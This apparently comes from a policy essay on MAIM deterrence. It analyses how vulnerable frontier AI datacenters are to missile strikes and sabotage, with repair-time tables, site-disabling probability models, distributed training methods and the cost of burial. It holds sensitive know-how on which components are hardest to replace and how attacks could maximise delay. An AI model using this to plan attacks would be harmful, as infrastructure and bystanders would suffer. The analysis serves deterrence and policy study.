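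Data losses like Amazon's would matter less to AI developers, because a model's weights and checkpoints fit on a tiny fraction of a large datacenter's storage and a developer can easily keep a spare set in another state. Each extra copy is another that could be stolen, but a company that kept its weights in a single building to protect them from spies could lose them for good in an air strike.

The targets were also much easier to reach than most frontier sites. Bahrain and the UAE are within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, while most of the United States is about 10,000 km from China. The largest AI campuses have several large buildings, so a single drone would probably disable only part of a campus, unless it damaged something all the buildings share. Neither Bahrain nor the UAE has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already under attack when it struck them, whereas a state that bombed a datacenter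 in Tennessee in peacetime would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

The attacks do weaken one objection to MAIM, that governments would regard a missile attack on a commercial datacenter as unacceptable. Iran and the United States have now both made such attacks, and by CNN's count in August they had hit at least five datacenters in the region, one of them Iranian. Iran justified its strikes by pointing to Amazon's work for the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, helped identify targets in the American campaign. The same argument could be used to justify strikes on the datacenters of other frontier AI companies with military customers.

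However, Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the buildings it hit. It suggests that Iran wanted to hurt Gulf economies, send a message to supporters of the American military, and disrupt daily life. In deterrence theory, this is closer to punishment than to denial. Punishment requires much less intelligence about targets, since any valuable building will do, whereas an attacker trying to stop a training run has to find the right one.

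Iran's attacks have had mixed results as punishment. According to CNN, insurance for datacenters has become much more expensive, and some clients are reconsidering new projects. But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to make investors hesitate over the UAE's AI plans. The Gulf states are rich, and they want AI badly enough to accept some risk. A great power that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would presumably accept more.

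### What a datacenter cannot run without

A datacenter stops if it loses its chips, cooling, electricity or network, and some of these are much harder to replace than others. The replacement times below are rough estimates for ordinary orders in the mid-2020s, when AI demand had made most of this equipment scarce.

| Part | Repair or temporary substitute | New equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Hours to days for a cut cable | Weeks to months for switches and optical equipment |
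| Cooling | Days to weeks for pipes and pumps | Six months to over a year for large chillers |
| Transformers | Weeks, if a suitable spare exists | One to two years for small units, two to four for the largest |
| Power plant | Weeks to months for rented generators | Three to seven years for large gas turbines |
| Chips | Days to weeks if they are intact but need cleaning, testing or rewiring | Four months to a year |
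| Building | Weeks to months for partial damage | One to two years, or a few months in an existing building |

Crews can work on the chips, cooling, and power equipment at the same time, so the slowest repair determines how long the site stays down. Suppose replacing the chips takes four months, the cooling eight months, and the transformer two years, but a borrowed transformer can be running in three months. The site is then down for eight months. The long waits for transformers and turbines therefore prolong the outage only when the owner cannot find a substitute.

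Owners can often repair damage or work around it. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, which supplied power to Silicon Valley. The utility rerouted electricity to avoid a blackout and had the substation working again after 27 days. When xAI opened its first Memphis datacenter in 2024, it used mobile gas turbines because the grid connection was not ready. It had fitted out the site, a former factory, in 122 days. These examples are unusually fast, but a government that saw an AI project as vital could give its repairs priority over other customers' orders.

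Chips are the most expensive part of a frontier datacenter, but for American companies they might not be the slowest part to replace. The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025 and about 36 million a year later, so chipmakers were adding around 1.75 million a month. At that rate, replacing every chip in Colossus 2, the largest site, would take about 25 days of world production. Because estimates of the world total are uncertain, it could take anywhere from two weeks to three months. New chips also take several months to manufacture, package and assemble, but the government could divert chips already in production from other buyers.

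China is already short of chips, so it would find replacing lost ones much harder than the United States would. A Chinese developer that lost 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to take replacements from another Chinese project. The same strike could therefore delay China longer than the United States, even if the buildings and power supply were equally quick to repair.

The chip supply chain is more concentrated than the datacenters. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took almost four years from the start of construction to mass production. Losing the Taiwanese factories would therefore stop most of the growth in computing power for years. But chips already in use would keep working, so a developer close to its goal could carry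 on. An attack on the supply chain would do more to slow a race that still had several years to run.

### How many sites an attacker has to disable

The chance that an attack stops a project depends on how many sites the project has and how many it needs. Suppose it has *N* equally useful sites, an attack disables each one with probability *p*, and the project needs at least *k* working sites to continue. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability that the project stops is

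$$P(\text{stop}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{N-i}$$

Here *i* is the number of sites that survive. The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which too few sites survive. For some example values, it gives the following chances of stopping the project.

| Sites (*N*) | Sites needed (*k*) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
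| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

An attacker with a 90% chance of knocking out each site would almost certainly stop a project that had 20 sites and needed five of them, because on average only two would survive. If the project could continue with one site, the same attack would probably fail. So having many sites protects a project only if it can continue with only a few of them, which depends on how well it can split its work between distant sites. This attacker would find it easier to stop a developer that has five sites and needs three than a developer with only one site.

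Real sites also differ greatly in computing power. SpaceXAI had about 90% of its computing power at two sites at the end of 2025, so it counts as a two-site project in this model, even if it also used many small datacenters. OpenAI had at least three sites large enough for a leading training run in late 2026. If one surviving site were enough, an attack with *p* = 0.9 at each site would have a 73% chance of disabling all three.

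The attacker also has to know about every site. If the project needs only one datacenter to continue, and the attacker has missed one, the project will continue even if the attacks on all the others succeed.

An attacker can raise the probability *p* by attacking the same site repeatedly, because the site survives only if every attack fails. If each attempt has an even chance of success, four attempts disable a site with probability 0.94. To have at least a 90% chance of disabling all of 20 sites, the attacker needs about eight attempts at each, or 160 in total, compared with four for a single site. Twenty times as many sites therefore require 40 times as many attacks, because the project can continue if even one site survives.

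### When the same problem disables several sites

The formula assumes that sites fail independently, which is often wrong. Sites can share a regional power grid, a cloud provider's management software, or a supplier whose equipment has a hidden flaw. In Bahrain, the damage spread across several availability zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separate zones protect well against a fire or a burst pipe, but an enemy can deliberately attack two of them.

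Shared weaknesses do the most harm to the projects that dispersal would otherwise protect best, as a small change to the model shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a single cause, such as an intrusion into shared software, disables all the sites together. Otherwise they fail independently, with a probability chosen so that each site's overall chance of failure is still 0.9. For a project with 20 sites that can continue with one, the chance of being stopped rises from 0.12 to 0.33. If the project needs five sites, the chance falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90.

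An attack on many datacenters at once may keep each of them down for longer than an attack on that one alone. A utility that loses one large transformer may have a spare or borrow one, but 20 sites that need transformers in the same month will compete for the same few spares.

In other cases the dependence helps the defender. The first attack alerts the developer, which can then disconnect its other networks, post guards, and copy its latest checkpoints to safer places. To surprise every site, an attacker has to hit them all at about the same time, which requires far more people and preparation.

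### Converting losses into delay

If a project's progress is proportional to its computing power, losing a fraction *f* of that power for *T* months costs

$$\text{delay} = f \times T$$

months of work. Losing half of it for eight months costs four months. If China were seven months behind, such an attack would close more than half of the gap, provided that China's own work continued undisturbed.

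By the same formula, an attacker would have to keep most developers' largest sites down for a very long time to cause the six-month delay that Delaney counts as serious. Fairwater Atlanta had at most 21% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so it would have to stay down for at least 29 months. New Carlisle, with 39% of Anthropic's, would have to stay down for 15 months. Only SpaceXAI was so concentrated that losing its two main sites for seven months would have caused that much delay. Each of these periods is longer than the Gulf sites had been offline by mid-September. Developers have changed their fleets considerably since these estimates.

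The assumption that research slows in proportion to lost computing power is only rough. If doubling a project's computing power makes research only 1.4 times as fast, then halving it for eight months delays research by about 2.3 months rather than four. But a training run that needs one very large site may stop completely when that site goes down, even if the company still has most of its chips. The formula works best for a large research programme with many separate experiments, which an intelligence recursion might resemble.

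A fast-growing developer can quickly replace lost computing power. Epoch AI expected Anthropic's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026. If a developer growing at that rate lost half of its chips, it would be back where it was six months earlier. Even without repairs, it would regain its old level in about three and a half months if new chips kept arriving on schedule. It would still have less than it had planned, but the attacker would have to keep destroying new sites to stop it from growing. A rival that wanted a long delay would need to strike repeatedly or disrupt chip production.

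### Reaching sites on another continent

Iran could hit the Gulf sites with drones and cruise missiles, but China would have far fewer ways to attack the American mainland. The missiles that can reach it from China, such as the DF-41 and the DF-5B, belong to China's nuclear forces. If China launched one with a conventional warhead, American commanders would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether it was aimed at a datacenter, and they might not believe even a truthful warning from Beijing.

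The United States has more conventional options for striking China than China has for striking it, including bombers and submarines that carry cruise missiles. An American attack would still have to get past Chinese air defences, and striking the Chinese mainland could also lead to nuclear war. But these options make an American threat of a limited air strike more believable than a Chinese one. The mutual vulnerability that MAIM assumes is therefore uneven. America has the advantage in air strikes, whereas Arnold thinks American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones.

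Covert sabotage on the ground would not trigger missile warnings. Delaney suggests that China could hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up datacenters. He places this just above cyberattacks on his ladder because the United States might not be able to prove who was responsible. However, cut cables and damaged grid connections are usually quick to repair, and hired criminals are unreliable. Police may catch one of them, and each extra site adds people who could talk.

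A better-organised operation could do more. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack several air bases on the same day, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Analysts using satellite images confirmed that Russia lost around a dozen aircraft, far fewer than the 41 Ukraine said it hit. Distance alone therefore does not protect a target. But the operation reportedly took 18 months to prepare, and the two countries had been at war for years. A state would have to place similar teams in the United States long before it knew which datacenters mattered, and their discovery could itself cause a crisis.

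The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst high above the United States could reach every site at once, so spreading datacenters across several states would offer little protection. Delaney thinks that the United States probably could not intercept every weapon if an attacker launched several, and that a few bursts could set AI development back by years. But the damage is hard to predict. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a single burst could black out a region but would probably damage few large transformers. Whatever its effect on datacenters, the pulse would also cut power to hospitals and water systems, and the United States would almost certainly treat it as a nuclear attack.

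A war over something else could make several of these options more likely. Delaney says that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. Iran, for example, hit datacenters in the Gulf only after it was already at war. A state may find it easier to add datacenters to its targets during a war than to start a war over them. But for MAIM to work, the threat has to deter in peacetime, while the rival is still deciding whether to race.

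### Why more sites mean a larger war

Having more sites lowers the chance that an attack succeeds and raises the scale of violence the attacker has to threaten. A government might present one explosion at a remote datacenter as a limited warning. Destroying 20 datacenters and some of the power plants that supply them would be a campaign across another country, close to the broader hostilities at the top of the MAIM escalation ladder.

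The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military counted about 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles. If China fired one for each of the 160 attempts in the earlier example, it would use up two-fifths of the force that deters a nuclear attack on China, and the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war to the Americans monitoring missile warnings. Four missiles fired at one site would still be terrifying, but American leaders could more easily believe that the attack was limited.

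Attacking more datacenters would also harm more bystanders. Many datacenters serve several companies, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Strikes on 20 datacenters would disrupt banks, hospitals and government offices unconnected to the AI project. The banks and other services that went down in the Gulf relied on a handful of damaged buildings. If some of the targets were abroad, the attacker would also have to bomb countries that might otherwise have stayed out of the conflict.

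People who favour dispersal say its main advantage is that a rival that can knock out the datacenters only by starting a major war will probably not attack, and both sides are safer as long as neither attacks. Mazarr's proposal to spread out American AI infrastructure relies on this reasoning. The reasoning works well if the rival can live with losing the race or expects to catch up later.

However, the same dispersal is more dangerous if the rival expects to be subjugated. A small attack that gained it a few months might have satisfied such a government. Once dispersal rules that out, the government must choose between accepting defeat and ordering a much larger attack. It also has a reason to act early, because new sites are added every year and each makes the attack harder. If a developer announced plans to expand from three large sites to 20, a frightened rival could have a strong incentive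 to strike while there were still three.

An attacker that wants only a delay, though, can hit just the one or two largest sites. Dispersal prevents this only if the developer also avoids depending heavily on any one site. A project with half of its computing power in one datacenter and the other half spread over 19 small ones would still lose four months if the large one were down for eight.

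## Training one model across many sites

The protection a developer gains from having 20 datacenters depends on how well chips in distant buildings can train a model together. Some companies already train models across their own campuses over dedicated fibre. Newer methods work over much weaker connections but are somewhat less efficient.

### Why training has favoured one site

A training run takes many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how every weight in the model should change to improve its predictions. Engineers call this set of changes the gradient. To divide the work, they usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups average their gradients so every copy changes in the same way, and only then start the next step.

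The gradient is as large as the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them) at two bytes each sends about 16 terabits per exchange. That takes 16 seconds on a link that carries one terabit per second. If the chips need five seconds to process a batch, they will be idle for about three-quarters of the time. More generally, the communication time per step is

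$$t = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{\text{link speed} \times H}$$

where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. For a trillion parameters, this gives the following times.

| Link speed | Exchange every step, 16 bits | Every 500 steps, 16 bits | Every 500 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
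| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

So a developer can either build a much faster link or exchange updates less often. Distance matters less, because a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about five milliseconds.

In ordinary training, one faulty machine can also hold up all the others. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at its Ohio site, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings work as a single machine. Training was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would be once every 28 minutes with 100,000 chips. The cluster still did useful work more than 85% of the time during the main training. Because all these buildings are in one place, Prometheus gives Meta more computing power but not a second site.

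### Linking campuses with new fibre

Large companies can keep the ordinary training method if they build fast enough links between sites. According to notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, Google trained Gemini across multiple sites and several clusters within each. NVIDIA tested the approach over a longer distance, training a model with 340 billion parameters at two datacenters about 1,000 km apart. Together, the datacenters ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. But the test used only about 3,000 chips, far fewer than a leading training run uses.

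Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates what a much larger run would need. It considers 23 datacenters next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, with 10 GW of power in total and 4,800 km of fibre connecting them. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 4.8 seconds. With links of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, each exchange of data between sites would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during these exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

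This design is theoretical, and the result depends on how much data the chips can usefully process between exchanges, called the batch. The analysts extrapolate from smaller models to get a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, or pieces of text. If the largest useful batch were ten times smaller, each step would take about half a second, but each exchange would take as long as before, so the exchanges would lengthen the run by almost half. A developer would then need a faster network or a different training method.

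Even without the threat of missiles, companies have a reason to spread training across sites, because no single place has enough electricity. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described power, permits and construction times as pushing training beyond a single site. By November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks that join clusters in different regions (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*). Epoch AI notes that American requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so several smaller sites may be ready sooner than one giant one.

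A single campus is still simpler to run. Long network links add points of failure, and a developer needs permits from several states to lay them. A new training method might also need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to make each site as large as they can, and to spread a training run across sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place.

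A run that companies spread for this reason is not necessarily harder to stop. If it needs every site, losing any one interrupts it, so an attacker has more targets to choose from. The developer can restart with the remaining sites, but only if their chips have enough memory and the slower pace is acceptable. The cables are also exposed, since nobody can guard 4,800 km of fibre. In Epoch AI's design, the cables form a ring, so one cut would leave all the sites connected through the rest of the ring, but two cuts would divide them. To keep them divided, a saboteur would have to keep cutting the cables as crews repaired them.

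### How sites can train with few exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in 2023. It works as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for *H* steps, using an ordinary training method called the inner optimiser.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends out the difference.
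4. A coordinating program averages the differences from all sites.
5. A second method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. All sites then start again from the new version.

If θ is the shared model and θ*ₘ* the copy at site *m* after its local steps, the average over *M* sites is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, one site lowers it to 0.90, and another lowers it to 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. The outer optimiser also uses momentum, which takes account of earlier rounds. If those rounds lowered the weight too, the optimiser might lower it further, perhaps to 0.90. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) say in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum produces much better models than averaging alone.

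With 500 local steps, communication for the trillion-parameter model in the table averages only 0.03 seconds per step on a one-terabit link. But the sites still send all 16 terabits at once, and the chips wait 16 seconds for the transfer to finish. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, and uses only four bits per value. If each step takes five seconds, the sites have 2,500 seconds to send four terabits, which requires a connection of 1.6 gigabits per second. Many datacenters already have one that fast.

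Training also tolerates poor connections well. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated the early training of a small language model over an imperfect long-distance link. When sites missed a fifth of the exchanges, the model's error rose by only about 2%. Corrupted data was more dangerous, because the sites exchanged compressed updates in which each block of 32 values shares one number that sets their scale. Errors in one in a million of the bits that store these scale numbers ended the run. Operators can prevent this by checking each packet and discarding damaged ones, so a saboteur with access only to the cable would probably do little lasting harm.

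The original DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the waiting by letting the sites' copies of the model differ slightly after each round instead of making them match exactly. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each group of chips keep training without waiting for the others. The coordinating program combines the updates that have arrived and leaves out any missing group. When a group returns, it loads the current model and resumes training.

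Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with simulated failures at a scale equivalent to 1.2 million chips. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that could drop faulty chips, while training with eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time. The failures were random hardware faults, so the test does not show how the system would handle a deliberate attack. But the design is well suited to surviving an attack on one site. If each group were in its own datacenter and one of the eight were destroyed, the run would lose an eighth of its chips and the other groups would continue. The coordinating program would become a more attractive target, though it runs on ordinary processors and is easy to duplicate.

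Chips can also join a training run partway through. In one experiment, a run started with four groups of chips, and up to 12 more groups joined for part of the time. The run finished in 62% of the time it would have taken with four groups, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips. After an attack, a developer could add chips that normally serve users as they become free. Google also mixed generations of its own chips in one run without loss of quality. Mixing chips from different makers is harder, and Anthropic would have to do that to use all its sites together.

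### What the separation costs

Local training makes the copies diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5. Extending that relationship to other numbers of equal-sized sites gives a rough estimate of how much computing power a developer would effectively lose by spreading training across them.

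| Sites | Extra computation needed | Equivalent number of sites without the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 50% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 79% | 11.2 |

Getting only 11 sites' worth of useful training from 20 datacenters would make little sense in peacetime if a fast network could avoid the loss. It would still be a very good result for a government whose largest site had been attacked.

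Google's recent tests suggest smaller losses. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that training in eight decoupled groups matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of two, five and nine billion parameters. Both findings could be right, because a moderate difference in computing power may barely affect an average test score. The researchers expect the method to do relatively better as models grow. But nine billion parameters is tiny by today's standards, and no public experiment has made the same comparison near frontier scale.

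### The largest runs so far

Distributed training uses several sites, which may all belong to one company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls it decentralised when the sites also have several owners. Most of the record attempts with low-communication methods are decentralised, because small companies and volunteers cannot afford a giant datacenter. The computation figures in the table use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

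| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Where it ran | Computation compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of chips over the internet | About 1/8,000 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Over the internet | About 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Over the internet; each participant had at least eight chips | About 1/1,000 |
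| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 chips in five American datacenters | About 1/760,000 |

Of these projects, Covenant-72B produced the most impressive finished model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Participants trained separately for 30 steps at a time, then shared updates that compression had made more than 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data at a conventional datacenter. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance on performance, but it does rule out a crippling effect. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and leading models have improved greatly since then.

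Orion-100B has more parameters but completed very little of its training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the run as a test of the system, which his company Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money. The company split the model's layers between machines instead of giving each site a full copy. It reports about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one datacenter. Including pauses for synchronisation, the speed was a little over half. The claim that Orion is the largest run of its kind is open to dispute, since the company 0G promotes a rival framework from 2025 with 107 billion parameters.

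The best evidence for what a large company could do comes from Google. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported that Google had trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links that carried only two to five gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on Google's tests, compared with 64.4% for models trained the ordinary way.

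All of this is far below frontier scale. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. If the largest runs have kept growing at their usual rate, it used about a ten-thousandth of what a leading run would use now. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will gather enough chips for that this decade.

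A shortage of chips would not hold back a state or a leading AI company, which could use the same methods at its own datacenters. The internet runs matter for MAIM mainly because they test these methods under difficult conditions. If strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections, a company that controls all its sites should find it easier. Nobody outside the companies knows how much quality a frontier model would lose if it were trained this way.

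Training across many sites can also involve few owners. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies would own the datacenters. A dispersed run would therefore still be exposed to intruders who got into its owner's systems.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

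Companies increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning after the main training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that passes a test. Software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is the same work as answering users, so small groups of chips can do it separately.

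The sites that produce attempts only need to receive the current weights and send back text. They can keep working with a version a few steps out of date while the new one arrives. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, one datacenter chip updates the model and publishes nine gigabytes of new weights about every ten minutes, while home computers generate the attempts. Sending a trillion-parameter model to each site that often, at one byte per parameter, would take about 13 gigabits per second per site. That is more bandwidth than DiLoCo needs, but an ordinary datacenter could easily get it.

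More than 800 groups of machines contributed attempts to INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised run of this kind that Epoch AI found. These groups used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model. At the same ratio, a leading project using 840,000 H100-equivalents would need about 168,000 of them for updating. By this summer, at least 13 sites were big enough for that, compared with five that could do an entire leading run within four months.

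An attacker would target the site that updates the model. But the developer could move this smaller job to another large site more easily than it could move the whole run, and the sites that produce attempts would only need a new address to send them to. Reinforcement learning can be spread across sites, but keeping it at one is still more convenient, and the company behind INTELLECT-2 trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single location.

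### The falling cost of a given ability

Sabotage is feasible partly because leading models need many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that this could change, which would make a regime based on the threat of sabotage less stable. Better algorithms already reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

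At that rate, the number of H100-equivalents needed to train a model as good as Grok 4 in 100 days would fall from 84,000 in July 2025 to about 21,000 by November 2026 and 2,600 by November 2028. Hundreds of datacenters might be able to host such a run. Competitive training runs can already be small. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in about two months with 2,048 chips, not counting earlier research and experiments.

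Improvements after the main training can save even more. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Most of these improved results on particular tests as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are old, and the gains from different techniques do not simply add up. But a project that has lost its largest site could still use such techniques to keep improving its existing model.

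Developers use the savings to train more ambitious models, so leading runs keep growing. Epoch AI expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. A 16 GW run would need about 13 sites with the power capacity of today's largest.

Which trend matters more for deterrence depends on what the rival fears. If the danger begins when AI reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to automate AI research, better algorithms will eventually bring that level within reach of small sites. If the danger is that one state gets far ahead, giant datacenters will stay important, because the leader can run the better algorithms on more chips. A strike on the largest sites could then remove the leader's advantage without stopping its work. A strike that halved a project's usable computing power would cancel out about eight months of algorithmic progress, slightly more than the average gap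 between American and Chinese models.

### Whether a recursion needs giant sites

The AI researchers in a recursion could work separately on small clusters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 10,000 researchers, that a server with eight chips could run ten of them, and that each had ten more chips for experiments. Running the researchers would take 8,000 chips, and their experiments would take another 100,000. These chips would fit into one site somewhat larger than Huawei's at Horinger, or into 100 ordinary datacenters with about 1,000 chips each. The links between the sites could be slow because the researchers would mostly exchange text, code and results.

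Much AI research already relies on small experiments. Cruz says Macrocosmos ran more than 700 experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters before it increased the model's size 67-fold in a month. OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If AI researchers could find most improvements through small experiments and add them after the main training, bombing the largest sites would leave most of the recursion intact.

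But small experiments can mislead. Reddy found that a very coarse one-bit code did no harm in the early training of a small language model, but it failed on a simpler task where he ran training to completion. Orion's roughly 750 preparatory experiments showed that the larger system would run, but the company stopped that system too early to learn how good the finished model would be. Researchers in a recursion who tested ideas only on small models could waste months on methods that fail at full scale. They would also need a large training run whenever they wanted a new base model that they could not get by improving the old one.

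Losing the giant sites might therefore slow a recursion without ending it. Suppose each generation takes three months, two for research on small clusters and one for a large training run. If the developer has to use smaller sites and the training run takes three times as long, each generation takes five months, and the recursion continues at 60% of its former speed. The slowdown could let a close rival catch up, but a rival two years behind would gain little.

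A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, expects a recursion to last long enough for rivals to notice and sabotage it. Spreading the training across many sites would make it harder to spot from above, though a spy with access to the company's systems could still find the sites. The threat of sabotage would then depend more on espionage and intrusion, and less on missiles.

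I think a recursion could run mostly at ordinary sites, but the fastest one would still use giant datacenters, and a state in a race would want that speed. The state would have reason to disperse its computing only if it expected an attack, and it could prepare to disperse while keeping its largest sites.

### How many sites a project can now fall back on

The number of datacenters that count depends on whether each must be able to handle a leading training run alone. OpenAI had at least three such sites in late 2026. If several sites can train one model together, many smaller ones count as well.

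Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 100 days at a site with 840,000 H100-equivalents, but loses the site before training starts. It has six other sites with 150,000 each. One of them would take 560 days to do the run alone. All six, using low-communication training, would take about 132 days, given the efficiency loss that Epoch AI's figures imply for six sites. The delay would fall from 15 months to one. This assumes that the developer takes all those chips away from other work and that the method performs as well on a frontier model as it has on much smaller ones.

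A company that has already linked its campuses with fast fibre takes less technical risk, because it can keep using the ordinary training method. Google is in the strongest position because it has trained leading models across several sites and developed the best-tested alternative for slower links, and it does not depend heavily on any one site. Anthropic now has perhaps half a dozen large sites, but only some could easily share a training run because their chips differ.

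At least the largest American developers can therefore now fall back on several sites instead of a single spare one. OpenAI and Anthropic probably each have three to six such sites, and Google probably has around a dozen, if it is willing to put other work aside. SpaceXAI still depends mainly on Memphis. Chinese developers could use the same published methods to combine their smaller datacenters, but they have far fewer spare chips.

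## Burying, hiding and defending datacenters

A developer that depends on a few large datacenters can try to protect them by burying them, hiding them or stationing air defences around them, instead of building more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that this would save a project from determined rivals. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, and estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for these estimates, but figures from other projects allow a rough check.

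### The cost and time of going underground

An ordinary AI datacenter costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Servers and network equipment make up $26 billion, and the other $12 billion pays for land, buildings, power and cooling. Burial raises only the $12 billion portion. The table shows the total cost if burial made construction three, five or ten times as expensive.

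| IT power | Above ground | Construction ×3 | Construction ×5 | Construction ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $4 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 GW | $38 billion | $62 billion | $86 billion | $146 billion |
| 5 GW | $190 billion | $310 billion | $430 billion | $730 billion |

A one-gigawatt site would cost $300 billion, the estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy*, only if burial made construction about 23 times as expensive. The estimate therefore fits a site of several gigawatts, larger than any now running. That is roughly the scale the paper has in view, since it discusses burying the world's largest supercomputer. But a state might settle for a smaller site. At today's density, a 100 MW site would hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 80 days.

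The estimate of construction time looks about right for new caverns. An ordinary datacenter takes one to two years to build. In the 1960s the United States took five years to dig and equip its command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Britain took ten years to build the Dinorwig hydroelectric station inside a Welsh mountain. Norway finished an underground ice hockey arena at Gjøvik in about two years, but a datacenter for a gigawatt of older chips would need more than 20 halls of that size. However, developers of large American sites sometimes wait more than four years for a grid connection, and they could dig in the meantime.

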